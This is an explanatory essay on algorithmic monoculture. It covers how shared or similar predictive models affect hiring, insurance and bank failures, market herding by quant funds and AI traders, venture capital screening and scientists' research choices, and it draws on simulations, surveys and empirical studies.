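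The objection is weaker in practice because large platforms such as Google and Netflix deliberately try options that don't look best. Even among greedy users, differences in taste or a few people who like risk can produce enough exploration for everyone. Firms that are hiring also have to explore, because only one of them can have the top candidate and the rest must try someone else.

To see whether this is enough, Hedden and Raghavan simulated greedy firms hiring from 100 candidates over 200 rounds. In each round, a candidate could work for only one firm and succeeded or failed with a fixed probability. Every firm saw the outcome of every hire. In the ordinary monoculture, all firms began with the same five past results for each candidate. In the polyculture, each firm began with its own five. In the ensemble, every firm began with all the firms' results, so with ten firms, each had 50 results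 per candidate.

Hedden and Raghavan measured regret, the gap in expected success between the best possible hires and the actual hires, added up over all rounds. The polyculture had less regret than the ordinary monoculture for every number of firms they tried, so competition for candidates had not forced the monoculture to explore enough to match it. But the ensemble had far less regret than either, and society ended up about as well informed under the ensemble as under the polyculture about who the best candidates were. The ensemble had more data than the ordinary monoculture, which makes that comparison uneven, but the comparison with the polyculture is fair because the firms collectively had the same information in both.

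### Exceptional people in these models

These results make it hard to object to a shared model merely because it is shared. If the aim is a high average, a good combination of models usually does better than keeping them separate.

However, Loi and van der Plas would dispute how the hiring models treat exceptional people. In these models, a score is a candidate's true value plus noise, so better candidates are harder to miss. In the simulation with 1,000 candidates, somebody six standard deviations above average would come top of nearly every list. The software in the Atari story marks Steve Jobs down because he is unusual. Averaging ten models that all make this systematic error would not remove it.

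Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) come closer to this case in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. They ask whether one dataset can produce several models that rarely all fail on the same person. If the failure comes from random choices made during training, retraining on the same data with new random choices can help. But suppose one good applicant in a thousand belongs to an unusual group, and the training data contain 1,000 people. As with the flood in the river example, there is a 37% chance that the data include nobody from the group, and then every model may reject its members, however many models there are. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 people. Dividing the original 1,000 among several lenders wouldn't help, because if the full dataset includes nobody from the group, no lender's share does.

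Cohen and colleagues conclude that running many models gives "false security" against such failures unless the models have independent data. This objection applies equally to an ensemble of models trained on the same records and to a polyculture of them. The unusual founder will get a loan only if some lender knows something that isn't in those records, or is willing to lend without knowing it.

### What a common shock would do to an ensemble

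None of these models includes a rare shock that affects everyone at once. The candidates' abilities and the options' success rates never change, and a mistake about one candidate doesn't make a mistake about the next more likely. No firm goes bankrupt either, so a bad round never reduces what a firm can do in the next. Hedden and Raghavan mention the farming analogy, in which one disease can destroy a whole crop, and reasonably say that an analogy is not enough to condemn monoculture. But their models leave out such shocks, so they can't show that a shared model is safe when one occurs.

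Suppose nine banks each have a model that may miss the signs of a coming recession, and a bank that misses them fails. The models have different data, and each has the same chance of missing the signs, independently of the others. The banks can each use their own model, or they can all follow the majority of the nine models.

| Chance that each model misses the recession | Decision rule | Average number of banks that fail | Chance that all nine fail |
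|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Own model | 2.7 | 0.002% |
| 30% | Majority of nine | 0.9 | 10% |
| 70% | Own model | 6.3 | 4% |
| 70% | Majority of nine | 8.1 | 90% |

When most models are likely to predict the recession, the ensemble cuts the average number of bank failures by two-thirds. But it makes a total collapse about 5,000 times as likely, because the banks either all fail or all survive. If most models will miss the recession, as they would a Black Swan, the ensemble increases both the average number of failures and the chance of total collapse, because the majority outvotes the few models that were right.

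Real models would share some of their errors, so the separate banks would be less safe than the table suggests. If all nine models were trained on the same records, and those records included no recession like this one, the models would probably all fail to predict it, whether or not anyone combined them. An ensemble reduces resilience most when its members contain different information, which is also when it improves accuracy most.

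A more cautious rule could help. The banks might stop lending whenever any three of the nine models predict a recession, although they would then refuse many good borrowers after false alarms. A single supplier could also restore the polyculture by giving each bank a different model's answer, which is what Hedden and Raghavan mean when they say that a monoculture can always match a polyculture by simulating it. But in the 30% case, any bank that switches from its own model to the majority's answer cuts its risk of failure from 30% to 10%. It would therefore have no reason to accept a single model's answer, even though the banks together would then face a one-in-ten chance that all nine fail.

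## What happens when insurers, banks and regulators rely on the same risk models?

In 1693 a French fleet attacked about 400 English and Dutch merchant ships that were sailing together. The losses came to around £1 million and bankrupted 33 of the ships' underwriters. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2021) uses the disaster to illustrate what can happen when much of an industry makes the same mistake. The underwriters made theirs without computer models. Insurers today get many of their estimates of catastrophe risk from a handful of suppliers, which could make such mistakes more common.

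### A simulated insurance market

Heinrich and colleagues tested this with a simulation of 20,000 insurable properties in four regions, where catastrophes strike each region at random. Insurers collect premiums, pay dividends, buy cover from reinsurers (firms that insure insurers) and go bankrupt when they can't pay claims. New firms enter the market, and firms that can't find enough business leave.

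Each firm uses one risk model to estimate its value at risk in each region, defined here as the loss that only one catastrophe in 200 should exceed. In the standard version, the firm accepts new customers only if its capital is at least twice the estimate.

As Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2019) explain in an earlier version of the paper, each of the four risk models underestimates the risk in a different region and overestimates it in the other three. All four are equally accurate overall. In one setting, every firm uses the same model. In the others, the firms divide equally between two, three or four models.

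The researchers ran each setting 400 times, with 4,000 simulated months in each run. They used identical catastrophes in every setting, so a run with four models had the same disasters, in the same months, as the corresponding run with one. They then counted the events that bankrupted more than 10% of firms:

| Risk models in use | Capital twice the estimate, with reinsurance | Capital twice the estimate, no reinsurance | Capital equal to the estimate, with reinsurance | Capital equal to the estimate, no reinsurance |
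|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4,212 | 4,385 | 22,486 | 21,928 |
| Two | 3,013 | 2,453 | 16,137 | 12,699 |
| Three | 1,981 | 1,686 | 12,419 | 7,952 |
| Four | 1,561 | 1,229 | 10,323 | 5,441 |

In the standard version, the number of large failures fell by 63%, from about 10.5 per run with one model to 3.9 with four. The worst events with one model bankrupted more than a third of all firms, while with four models very few events bankrupted more than 27%. The average number of active insurers rose from 54 to about 66. Customers also benefited, as the number of uninsured properties halved while premiums rose by less than 1%.

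Extra capital reduced large failures more than using a variety of risk models did. With reinsurance and a single model, doubling the capital requirement cut large failures by 81%. Going from one model to four at the lower requirement cut them by 54%, and doing both cut them by 93%. But holding extra capital has a cost in ordinary years, whereas using more models costs nothing in the simulation.

Whenever firms used more than one model, large failures were more common with reinsurance than without it, because a bankrupt reinsurer leaves many insurers with unpaid claims. However, reinsurance reduced the number of uninsured properties in almost every setting.

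### How much the assumptions decide

The simulation's main result follows partly from its design. Suppose an insurer has 200 of capital, so it can accept an estimated loss of 100 in each region, but its model estimates half the true loss in one region and twice the true loss in each of the others. The true loss is then 200 in the first region, which would use up all the insurer's capital, and 50 in each of the others. The insurer has unknowingly taken on four times as much risk in the first region as in any other.

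If every insurer uses the same model and it underestimates the risk in one region, a severe catastrophe there threatens them all. With four models, it mainly threatens the quarter of insurers whose model underestimated that region. Heinrich and colleagues assumed that no two models underestimated the same region, so it is unsurprising that fewer firms failed together. The simulation is useful because it estimates the size of this effect when firms can also buy reinsurance, change their prices and leave the market.

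The increase in coverage probably has the same cause, though the connection is less obvious. With one model, every insurer overestimates the risk in the same three regions and is reluctant to take customers there. With four models, every region has some insurers that underestimate its risk, so some of the extra customers are covered only because of their insurer's error.

Real models probably share some errors, since their designers study the same hurricanes and earthquakes. If all four models also underestimated the risk in a fifth region, a catastrophe there would threaten every firm, no matter how many of them the market used.

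The simulation also leaves out the ensemble, the main defence of monoculture in the previous section. If the true loss in a region is 100, one model estimates 50 and the other three estimate 200, so their average is 162.5. An insurer using the average would overestimate the risk in every region, so it would have no blind spot, but it would turn away more customers. The results are evidence that four models are better than one, but they don't show that insurers should use them separately instead of combining them.

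Heinrich and colleagues say their results represent "an entirely hypothetical world". They chose plausible parameter values for the simulation but did not fit it to data on real insurers.

### Certified models and the Bermuda survey

Solvency II, the European Union's insurance rules, took effect in 2016 and requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. An insurer can calculate this amount with a standard formula or, if its supervisor approves, with its own model. To get approval, it must document and test the model thoroughly, which a small firm can't easily afford to do for its own hurricane model. Heinrich and colleagues argue that insurers buy their models from so few vendors partly because of these strict requirements.

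Their evidence on the vendors comes from Bermuda, a centre of the catastrophe insurance industry, where the regulator asks large insurers which vendors' models they use. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2024 Report* (2025) has more recent figures:

| Vendor models used (% of insurers) | 2011 | 2017 | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR only | 6.1 | 18.9 | 37.1 | 42.4 | 50.0 |
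| RMS only | 33.3 | 40.5 | 34.3 | 27.3 | 36.7 |
| AIR and RMS | 36.4 | 40.5 | 28.6 | 30.3 | 13.3 |
| EQECAT with one or both of the others | 24.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **One model in total** | 39.4 | 59.4 | 71.4 | 69.7 | 86.7 |

The share of insurers using a single model has more than doubled since 2011, but the percentages imply samples of only 30 to 40 insurers, so a few firms can change the share a lot. The increase is weak evidence that Solvency II led insurers to rely on one model, because the share was already rising before the rules took effect and Bermuda has its own capital requirement.

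The share is also a poor measure of monoculture, which depends on how much firms differ from one another. The market lost variety when EQECAT disappeared. But a firm that uses both AIR and RMS shares a model with every other firm, so dropping one makes it less like the firms that still use that model. By 2024 the Bermuda market resembled the simulation's two-model setting, which had 28% fewer large failures than the one-model setting but almost twice as many as the four-model one.

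The Bermuda Monetary Authority warns that if vendors' models underestimate losses, the whole industry's capital could suffer. Insurers make some allowance for this. In 2024, 41% had also developed their own models, and on average insurers added a safety margin of 11.9% to their models' estimates, up from 6.6% in 2020. That margin would help little against an error as large as the simulation's, since it would raise an estimate of 50 to only about 56 when the true loss was 100.

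Insurers' capital offers more protection. According to the Authority, the average loss in the worst 1% of years would use up 29.5% of it after reinsurance, or 43.4% before. If the true loss were twice as large, the figures would be 59% and 87%, so a typical insurer would survive even if its reinsurers paid nothing. These averages leave out some outliers, and weaker firms could still fail. But a shared error would probably have to be very large to bring down most of the market.

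### Two banks and two assets

Banks can endanger one another without sharing a model if each reduces its own risk in the same way. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) analysed this problem in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. A bank that spreads its money over several assets is less likely to fail, but if every bank does so in the same way, the banks that do fail are more likely to fail together.

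Suppose two banks each invest 100, and each fails if it loses more than 30. They can buy two assets, A and B. In any year, each asset has a 9% chance of losing half its value and a 1% chance of losing all of it, independently of the other.

If one bank buys only A and the other buys only B, each has a 10% chance of failing, because it fails whenever its asset falls. The chance that both fail is 10% × 10% = 1%.

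Now suppose that both banks split their money equally between A and B. If one asset loses half its value, each bank loses 25 and survives. The banks fail if either asset becomes worthless or if both lose half their value. The chance of this is

(1 − 0.99²) + 0.09² = 1.99% + 0.81% = 2.8%

Because the banks own the same things, they always fail together.

| | Each bank's chance of failing | Chance that exactly one fails | Chance that both fail |
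|---|---|---|---|
| One bank holds A, the other B | 10% | 18% | 1% |
| Both hold half A and half B | 2.8% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Both hold half A and half B, and can lose up to 50 | 0.19% | 0% | 0.19% |

A bank's chance of failure is lowest, at 2.8%, when it splits its money roughly equally, so a bank that cares only about its own survival will do that. But this split nearly triples the chance that both banks fail.

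Whether society should object depends on how much worse it is to lose two banks at once than to lose one. Beale and colleagues set the cost of k simultaneous failures at k^s, so a higher s makes the damage rise faster with the number of failures. In this example, the expected cost is 0.18 + 0.01 × 2^s with separate holdings and 0.028 × 2^s with identical holdings. Separate holdings are better only if 2^s is above 10, which means that losing both banks is more than ten times as bad as losing one. That could be true if the two banks were the whole banking system, since no bank would be left to lend, but it is less plausible for two small banks among hundreds.

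In the last row of the table, each bank has more capital and can lose up to 50 without failing. Identical holdings would then be safer than separate holdings are in the first row, both for each bank and for the system.

### Capital rules and forced selling

A capital rule can make banks act alike even if each bank's model is right about the risks it faces. Danielsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) made this argument in *An Academic Response to Basel II*, which criticised a proposed revision of the international rules on bank capital. They objected that the rules treated market risk as something banks measure but don't affect. When many banks sell at once, they cause the price falls their models are supposed to predict.

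Suppose ten banks each have 6 units of capital, and a rule requires each to hold capital equal to three times the loss that its portfolio should exceed on only one day in 100. If their models' estimate of that loss is 2% of the portfolio, each bank can hold assets worth 6 / (3 × 0.02) = 100. After a turbulent week, the models' estimate rises to 2.5%. Each bank can now hold only 80, so it has to sell 20.

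One bank could sell 20 without much effect on the market, but when ten banks have to sell 200 between them, prices fall and become more volatile. If the models then raise the estimate to 3%, each bank can hold only 67 and must sell again. It will have to sell even more if the fall in prices has reduced its capital.

Using ten different models would only partly solve this problem. Their risk estimates might rise on different days, which would spread out the sales, but any reasonable model's estimate will rise when prices become more volatile. The rule then forces all the banks to respond in the same way.

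A common rule can also lead banks to buy the same assets. Under American rules adopted in 2001, a bank needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans, but only $1.60 for every $100 of top-rated securities backed by such loans. Banks that wanted to make the most of their capital therefore had a reason to prefer the securities. Three agencies issued nearly all the ratings, and because the regulators relied on those ratings, the agencies' errors became a problem for many banks at once.

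Later rules address some of these criticisms. Basel III, which regulators agreed after the 2008 crisis, lets them require extra capital in good times and release it in bad ones. The Bank of England released it in March 2020 by cutting the extra requirement on British lending from 1% to zero. Basel III also limits banks' total borrowing without using a risk model. Both measures make forced sales less likely, but banks still have to calculate much of their capital requirement from estimates of risk.

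### The quantitative funds of August 2007

Investors can also be forced to sell together without any capital rule. In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares suffered the worst losses in their history. Such funds buy some shares and sell others short, which means selling borrowed shares and hoping to buy them back for less. They balance the two so that market-wide rises and falls should have little effect on the funds.

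*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) describes how the funds lost heavily on 7 and 8 August even though the stock market moved relatively little. Some of the most consistently profitable funds reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30%. On 10 August, the prices that had moved against them largely recovered.

The funds keep their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. If N is the number of shares, the amount invested in each one is

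−(1/N) × (the share's return yesterday − the average return yesterday)

This strategy also lost money that week, but it had shown no sign of stress during an earlier hedge fund crisis in August 1998.

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large investor had to close a similar portfolio quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage-related investments. It sold the shares it owned and bought back those it had sold short. This lowered the price of shares that other funds owned and raised the price of shares they had sold short. Those funds then cut their positions to limit their losses, which moved prices further in the same directions.

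Borrowing made the losses larger. As more money went into these strategies, they became less profitable, and funds borrowed more to keep their returns up. A fund with positions worth eight times its capital loses 16% of that capital when the positions lose 2%.

The explanation rests on indirect evidence, and Khandani and Lo call it tentative. Khandani and Lo (2011) later used transaction data and found signs that the selling had begun in July. They also concluded that, starting on 8 August, traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell suddenly withdrew much of their money, which would have made it harder for the funds to sell without moving prices.

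The funds ended up with similar portfolios because they had applied similar methods to the same market, even though they were competitors who guarded their methods and had not bought a common model from a vendor. Counting separate models can therefore overstate how much they differ. The recovery on 10 August suggests that the models' predictions still had some value. The funds lost money mainly because too many of them held the same positions and could not wait for prices to recover.

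### Do AI traders herd?

AI could make traders more alike, but in some experiments it has made them less likely to copy one another. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic experiments on herding with large language models in place of people. As in the earlier example of Ann, Bob and Carol, each participant had private information and could see what others did.

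The AI agents made more rational decisions than people and relied mainly on their own information instead of following the market. Hansen and Lee infer that AI investment advice could lead to fewer bubbles. But they could also make the agents herd by telling them to maximise profit in situations where following others is most profitable. A trading firm would probably give its agents a similar instruction.

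Traders can also act alike without copying anyone. An experiment of this kind gives participants separate pieces of information, but a thousand copies of one model might all read the same news report and misunderstand it in the same way. They would then all sell, even though each copy relied on its own analysis, as the agents in the experiment mostly did.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) analyse this risk mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They consider many AI agents that firms have built on the same foundation model, a general-purpose model that can be adapted to many tasks. They show that adding more agents can't reduce the risk from a fault in the shared model.

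Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of making a disastrous trade on a given day. If their errors are independent, then on the worst 1% of days about 4% of agents in a group of 100 make such a trade, and about 1.3% in a group of 10,000. If the errors all come from the same fault, every agent makes the disastrous trade on those days, however large the group. The average number of disastrous trades is the same in both cases. Nagaraj and Lee call their numerical parameters illustrative, so their analysis shows how such a failure could happen, not how likely it is.

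Experiments with AI traders in simulated markets have had conflicting results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models generally traded close to the asset's underlying value in a type of market where human traders tend to produce bubbles and crashes. But their final results were more alike than people's, which the paper takes as a sign of less varied strategies. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that AI traders showed many of the patterns found in human investors, and that some of their markets produced bubbles.

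*Machine Spirits* (2026) suggests that AI traders may have seemed to calm markets in earlier experiments because those experiments used too few kinds of them. In its own experiment, with six traders and 50 rounds, different language models behaved very differently. It argues that adding a new kind of AI trader won't necessarily make prices more stable, because the others will adapt to it. Using a variety of models could therefore make shared mistakes less likely and still make the market more volatile.

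The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the G20 countries, warned in 2024 that common AI models and data "could lead to increased correlations in trading, lending and pricing", as Investment Executive reported. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that AI trading strategies could lead firms to take similar positions, known as herding, and amplify a shock. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank is now working with regulators abroad to study how AI agents might affect trading, with a focus on herding.

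These are warnings about what could happen as firms use more AI. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly" (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*). Members of a group that advises the Bank said that firms with different AI models could still suffer related failures, partly because they depend on the same services (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

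### Common standards and the failures of 2008

The best argument for common standards is that they can remove bad models. Heinrich and colleagues can't test this because all their models are equally accurate. They acknowledge that Solvency II's quality control probably has substantial benefits, and that other researchers credit the rules with reducing insurers' risks.

Suppose ten insurers each use their own uncertified model, and each has a 10% chance of going bankrupt in any year, independently of the others. On average one fails every year, and five or more fail in the same year about once in 600 years. Now suppose they all switch to the same certified model, which has only a 2% chance of bankrupting its users in any year. The average falls to one failure every five years, but all ten go bankrupt together about once in 50 years.

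Certification prevents 80% of the bankruptcies in this example, a large benefit to weigh against the greater risk of a collapse. Insurers would lose less variety by switching to a certified model if the uncertified models already shared many of their errors, as the underwriters of 1693 did. A regulator could also certify several good models, but the cost of approval may leave only a few vendors willing to offer them.

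Another objection is that the financial system had plenty of variety in 2008 and nearly collapsed anyway. Lehman Brothers was an investment bank, Washington Mutual took deposits from households, AIG was an insurer, and the Reserve Primary Fund was a money-market fund, which investors treated much like a bank account. They had different regulators, yet within two weeks in September, Lehman and Washington Mutual failed, AIG needed a government rescue, and the fund could no longer pay its investors in full.

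The American housing market connected four different kinds of institution. Washington Mutual had made risky home loans, AIG had guaranteed securities backed by such loans, Lehman had invested heavily in property, and the Reserve Primary Fund had lent money to Lehman. These links are strong evidence that having different kinds of institution does not by itself protect a financial system. They weaken the argument for response diversity less, because it requires institutions to react differently to the same shock. But regulators would find that much harder to check in advance, because it depends on which shock comes next.

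The crisis also showed the value of having some firms in better condition than others. JPMorgan Chase was strong enough to buy Washington Mutual, as it had bought the investment bank Bear Stearns that March with financial help from the Federal Reserve. Heinrich and colleagues note that few real insurers file for bankruptcy, because stronger rivals usually take over those in trouble. Their simulation leaves out such rescues, so it may overstate the number of bankruptcies in ordinary times. But after a shock that hit every insurer's blind spot at once, there might be no insurer strong enough to buy the others.

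## Do predictive tools pass over the exceptional company, candidate or discovery?

A financial system that never failed could still deprive society of a great deal if it never funded anything new. Loi and van der Plas care most about such missed gains, but they illustrate them only with imagined cases. Other researchers have studied what happens when investors, recruiters and scientists use data and predictive tools.

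### Investors with data tools

Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies and earn most of their money from a few of them. Firms have traditionally found about 60% of their investments through their professional networks, according to *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists* (Crumling, 2024). In recent years, dozens of firms have built software that tracks startups and scores their prospects, using patterns in the histories of earlier startups.

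In *Data-driven Investors*, Bonelli (2023) studied how firms' investments changed after they adopted such tools. Crumling notes that Bonelli inferred adoption from job advertisements, since a firm that wants to build this software has to hire people who can.

Bonelli also measured how new each startup's business was. The HEC Paris interview *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs* describes the method, which compares the text of a startup's business description with those of earlier startups in the same industry that had received venture capital. A startup that delivers groceries through an app would score high on this "backward-similarity" because many others have tried the same thing, while one with a novel product would score low.

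After adopting data tools, venture capital firms invested more in familiar kinds of business. Among those businesses, more of the startups they chose survived and raised further funding. But the firms also became less likely to fund breakthroughs, meaning startups that went on to list on the stock market or obtain highly cited patents. The likely reason, according to the economist Mazet Sonilhac in *Looking at venture capitalists in the rearview mirror*, is that a model trained on past startups has little relevant data for assessing a new one that differs radically from all of them.

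A firm that had become more cautious might buy the software and also choose safer companies, even if the software didn't affect its choices. Bonelli therefore used the launch of Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power and made software and web businesses cheaper to start. As more of these businesses appeared, investors in those industries suddenly had more startups to assess and so more reason to automate the work, whether or not they had become more cautious.

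The results suggest that the tools caused the change, but cheap computing may also have changed which startups existed. If it brought many imitators, investors would have funded more familiar businesses even without new software. Bonelli describes the variation in automation only as "plausibly exogenous", meaning that it probably had no other connection to the firms' choices.

Fewer failures can be a bad bargain for an investor. Suppose a firm invests 1 in each of 100 startups, and its choices change as follows:

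| Outcome for each startup | Startups before data tools | Startups after data tools |
|---|---|---|
| Returns nothing | 60 | 50 |
| Returns 1.5 | 38 | 49 |
| Returns 40 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total returned on 100 invested** | **137** | **113.5** |

The firm has ten fewer failures, but its profit falls from 37 to 13.5. The change would raise profit only if a rare success returned less than 16.5, the total return from the 11 additional modest successes. Bonelli's finding that major successes became less common is therefore a reason for concern, but the harm depends on how many fewer there were and how much each was worth.

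Unlike the toy bank, a venture capital firm shares in the gains when a company does extremely well, so it has a reason to drop tools that miss the best investments. But it may not notice the misses. Suppose a firm makes 20 investments a year for ten years, and its software halves the chance that each becomes a major success, from 2% to 1%. The firm should then expect two major successes instead of four. Yet a firm whose chance stayed at 2% would also have two or fewer about 24% of the time, so the result could easily be bad luck. The firm would notice the fall in ordinary failures much sooner.

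A firm could also miss this problem if it judges its tools by the number of successful exits, in which an investor sells its stake at a profit. *Data-Driven Venture Capital (DDVC)* (2021) matched startups backed by data-driven firms with startups backed by others, and reports that adopting a data-driven strategy tended to increase the number of successful exits. This doesn't contradict Bonelli, because a modest sale to a larger company can count as a successful exit. A firm could therefore have more successful exits and still fund fewer breakthroughs.

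### Startups outside the usual hubs

Crumling's own results are more favourable to data tools. The study covers 927 American venture capital firms from 2010 to 2022, and counts a firm as data-driven from when it first hired someone to work on data. About two-thirds of American venture capital activity takes place in California, Massachusetts and New York. After adopting data tools, firms made 15% more investments a year outside those states, or about half an extra investment per firm. In areas that had seen fewer than 25 venture capital investments in five years, the increase was 60%, though from a very low base.

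Growth might lead a firm both to hire data scientists and to invest outside the usual hubs. Crumling checked this by looking at firms that had hired a new venture partner, a sign of growth unrelated to data. Those firms also made more investments, but only inside the usual hubs.

Data-driven investments outside the hubs failed more often than those inside, but they also more often became major successes, meaning that the startup went public or reached a private valuation of $1 billion. We would expect this combination from exploration, and it is roughly what Loi and van der Plas feared prediction would eliminate.

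In a later summary for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), Crumling reports that data-driven firms made about 20% more investments outside their usual places and industries, but no more overall. They were especially likely to back first-time founders and people who had not attended elite universities. Activity then rose by 10% to 30% in regions with little venture capital, as other investors noticed the local startups. An unusual investment can thus inform others, as an overconfident entrepreneur's choice does.

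The summary's evidence on success is weaker than it looks, because it compares only startups that survived their early funding rounds. If investors give up sooner on struggling startups that are far away, the distant startups that survive will be stronger on average, even if investors chose no better in the first place. Crumling's earlier version mentions this as a possible explanation for the higher failure rate.

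Crumling and Bonelli could both be right. A startup in Ohio may be outside an investor's network and still have a business much like a hundred earlier ones in California. Even a firm that enters a new industry can choose the most familiar business in it. Data tools might therefore lead investors to new places and new people while making them more conservative about ideas.

The findings on success can also both be true. Suppose a firm makes 20 investments a year. Before it adopts data tools, it makes 17 in the hubs, each with a 5% chance of major success, and three elsewhere, each with a 4% chance. Afterwards it makes an average of 16.5 in the hubs, each with a 4% chance, and 3.5 elsewhere, each with a 5% chance. Its distant investments have improved and now do better than those in the hubs, as Crumling found. But its expected number of major successes has fallen from 0.97 a year to about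 0.84, in line with Bonelli's result.

Society loses only if no other investor backs the startups that these firms pass over. A less data-driven competitor could profit by backing them, and a partner at a data-driven firm could overrule the software. Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues (2026) interviewed people working on AI in venture capital and found that humans still make the final investment decisions. However, the software often screens startups before any human does. In Saïd Business School's *Algorithms are deciding which startups get seen by venture capitalists*, Hellmann describes AI as "gatekeeping infrastructure" between the startups a firm finds and those its partners look at. Partners can't back a founder whose application the software has filtered out before they see it. But the professional networks that preceded the software also kept out founders who didn't know the right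 people.

### Choosing whom to interview

The same issue arises in hiring. The best evidence is *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020), which uses a Fortune 500 company's records to compare two kinds of algorithm with human recruiters in choosing whom to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science.

They built an ordinary supervised-learning model that selects the applicants predicted to be most likely to receive and accept an offer if interviewed. They also built an exploring algorithm, based on the upper-confidence-bound rule, that raises the scores of applicants whose predictions are less certain. Both algorithms updated their estimates as results came in.

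| Who chooses the interviewees | Interviewees hired | Interviewees who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Ordinary supervised learning | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

The ordinary model's results support part of Loi and van der Plas's argument. Using it to choose interviewees would have more than tripled the share who were hired, but cut the number of Black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. The model favoured groups with a proven record at the company, and applicants from other groups had less chance to build such a record.

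But the exploring algorithm selected more than twice as many Black and Hispanic applicants as the human recruiters did, and 27% of its choices would have been hired, compared with 10% of theirs. It would have produced five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary model, because it used some interviews to gain information. A company that replaced its recruiters with this algorithm would have interviewed a more varied group of applicants.

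The proportion of Black and Hispanic interviewees is only a rough measure of exploration, since people can also be unusual in their education or work history. Li and colleagues tested a version of the exploring algorithm that had no data on race, ethnicity or gender. It still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had, so other details in their applications must have made their prospects uncertain or promising.

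The recruiters' poor results also count against the idea that human judgement reliably spots hidden talent. Among interviewed applicants, those whom recruiters were most likely to select were no more likely to be hired than the rest. Li and colleagues cite research on why screening goes wrong, including a study in which recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV. In another, a recruiter at an elite firm said they loved anyone who played squash. Recruiters who share a hobby or a background will tend to reject the same people, so their mistakes don't give every unusual applicant a chance.

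The 32% and 27% are estimates, since nobody knows what would have happened to applicants the company never interviewed. Li and colleagues inferred it from similar applicants who were interviewed. For example, if the company interviewed one in five people with a certain kind of CV and hired a quarter of those interviewed, the researchers assumed it would also have hired a quarter of the rest had it interviewed them.

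This would be misleading if recruiters had seen signs of quality that were missing from the data. Li and colleagues think this unlikely, because recruiters had little more than the CV and did not meet the applicants. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were stricter than others. If recruiters had been good at spotting hidden quality, the applicants chosen by the stricter ones should have done better in interviews, but they did not.

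A harder problem is that Li and colleagues ran the exploring algorithm on past applications, so it could learn only from people whom the recruiters had interviewed. If the company had never interviewed a certain kind of applicant, the kind who matters most to Loi and van der Plas, the algorithm had no data on how such people would have done.

### Why a high hiring rate can miss brilliance

The company's hiring rate is also a poor measure of rare brilliance. Suppose that 30% of interviewees from group A get jobs and each hire produces 1 unit of value. Only 20% from group B get jobs, and most of these hires also produce 1 unit, but one in a hundred produces 200. From 100 interviews in each group, the company can expect 30 units from group A and about 60 from group B. A model that maximises the number of hires would still choose group A.

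An exploring algorithm with the same goal would also eventually stop selecting people from group B for interviews, once it learned that the company hires fewer of them. Exploration improves the algorithm's predictions of its target, so it won't find exceptional people if the target doesn't count exceptional results.

Li and colleagues looked at performance ratings and promotions for a small number of people who were hired. Their models' scores were more positively related to both than the scores from a model of the recruiters' choices. This is reassuring about ordinary performance. But a rating scale has a top mark, so it may not distinguish a very good employee from someone who would transform the company, and the sample is too small to include many such people.

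An exploring algorithm might have been better for the imagined Steve Jobs than either the aptitude software or a typical recruiter. If few people in its data resembled him, the algorithm would have raised his score because its prediction was uncertain. The study makes that outcome plausible, but measuring how often exploration finds people like him would require data on many people's whole careers.

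### Scientists who use AI

Loi and van der Plas imagined software steering Alexander Fleming towards experiments likely to advance his career. The largest study of AI and scientists' choices finds signs of a similar conflict between personal success and wider exploration. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* later accepted, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

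Researchers trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and checked its decisions against human experts' decisions. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier than their peers who didn't.

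To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used software to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with similar papers close together. They then measured how widely the points spread in repeated samples of papers. The typical spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 narrower fields. Hao and colleagues also found that AI was associated with 22% less engagement between scientists in the research that followed.

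The most likely reason is that AI tools need data. Hao and colleagues found that scientists used AI disproportionately on topics with plenty of data, and that AI use had almost no relationship to a topic's original impact or funding. Fields with little data might then receive less attention, even if they contain more important questions.

However, the 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, and science as a whole has not necessarily narrowed by that amount. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. If scientists wrote them in addition to their other papers, the overall range of topics would be at least as wide as before. It would shrink only if AI papers replaced papers on other subjects. This effect may grow as more scientists use AI, and the share of biology papers that use it has risen about 50-fold since 1980.

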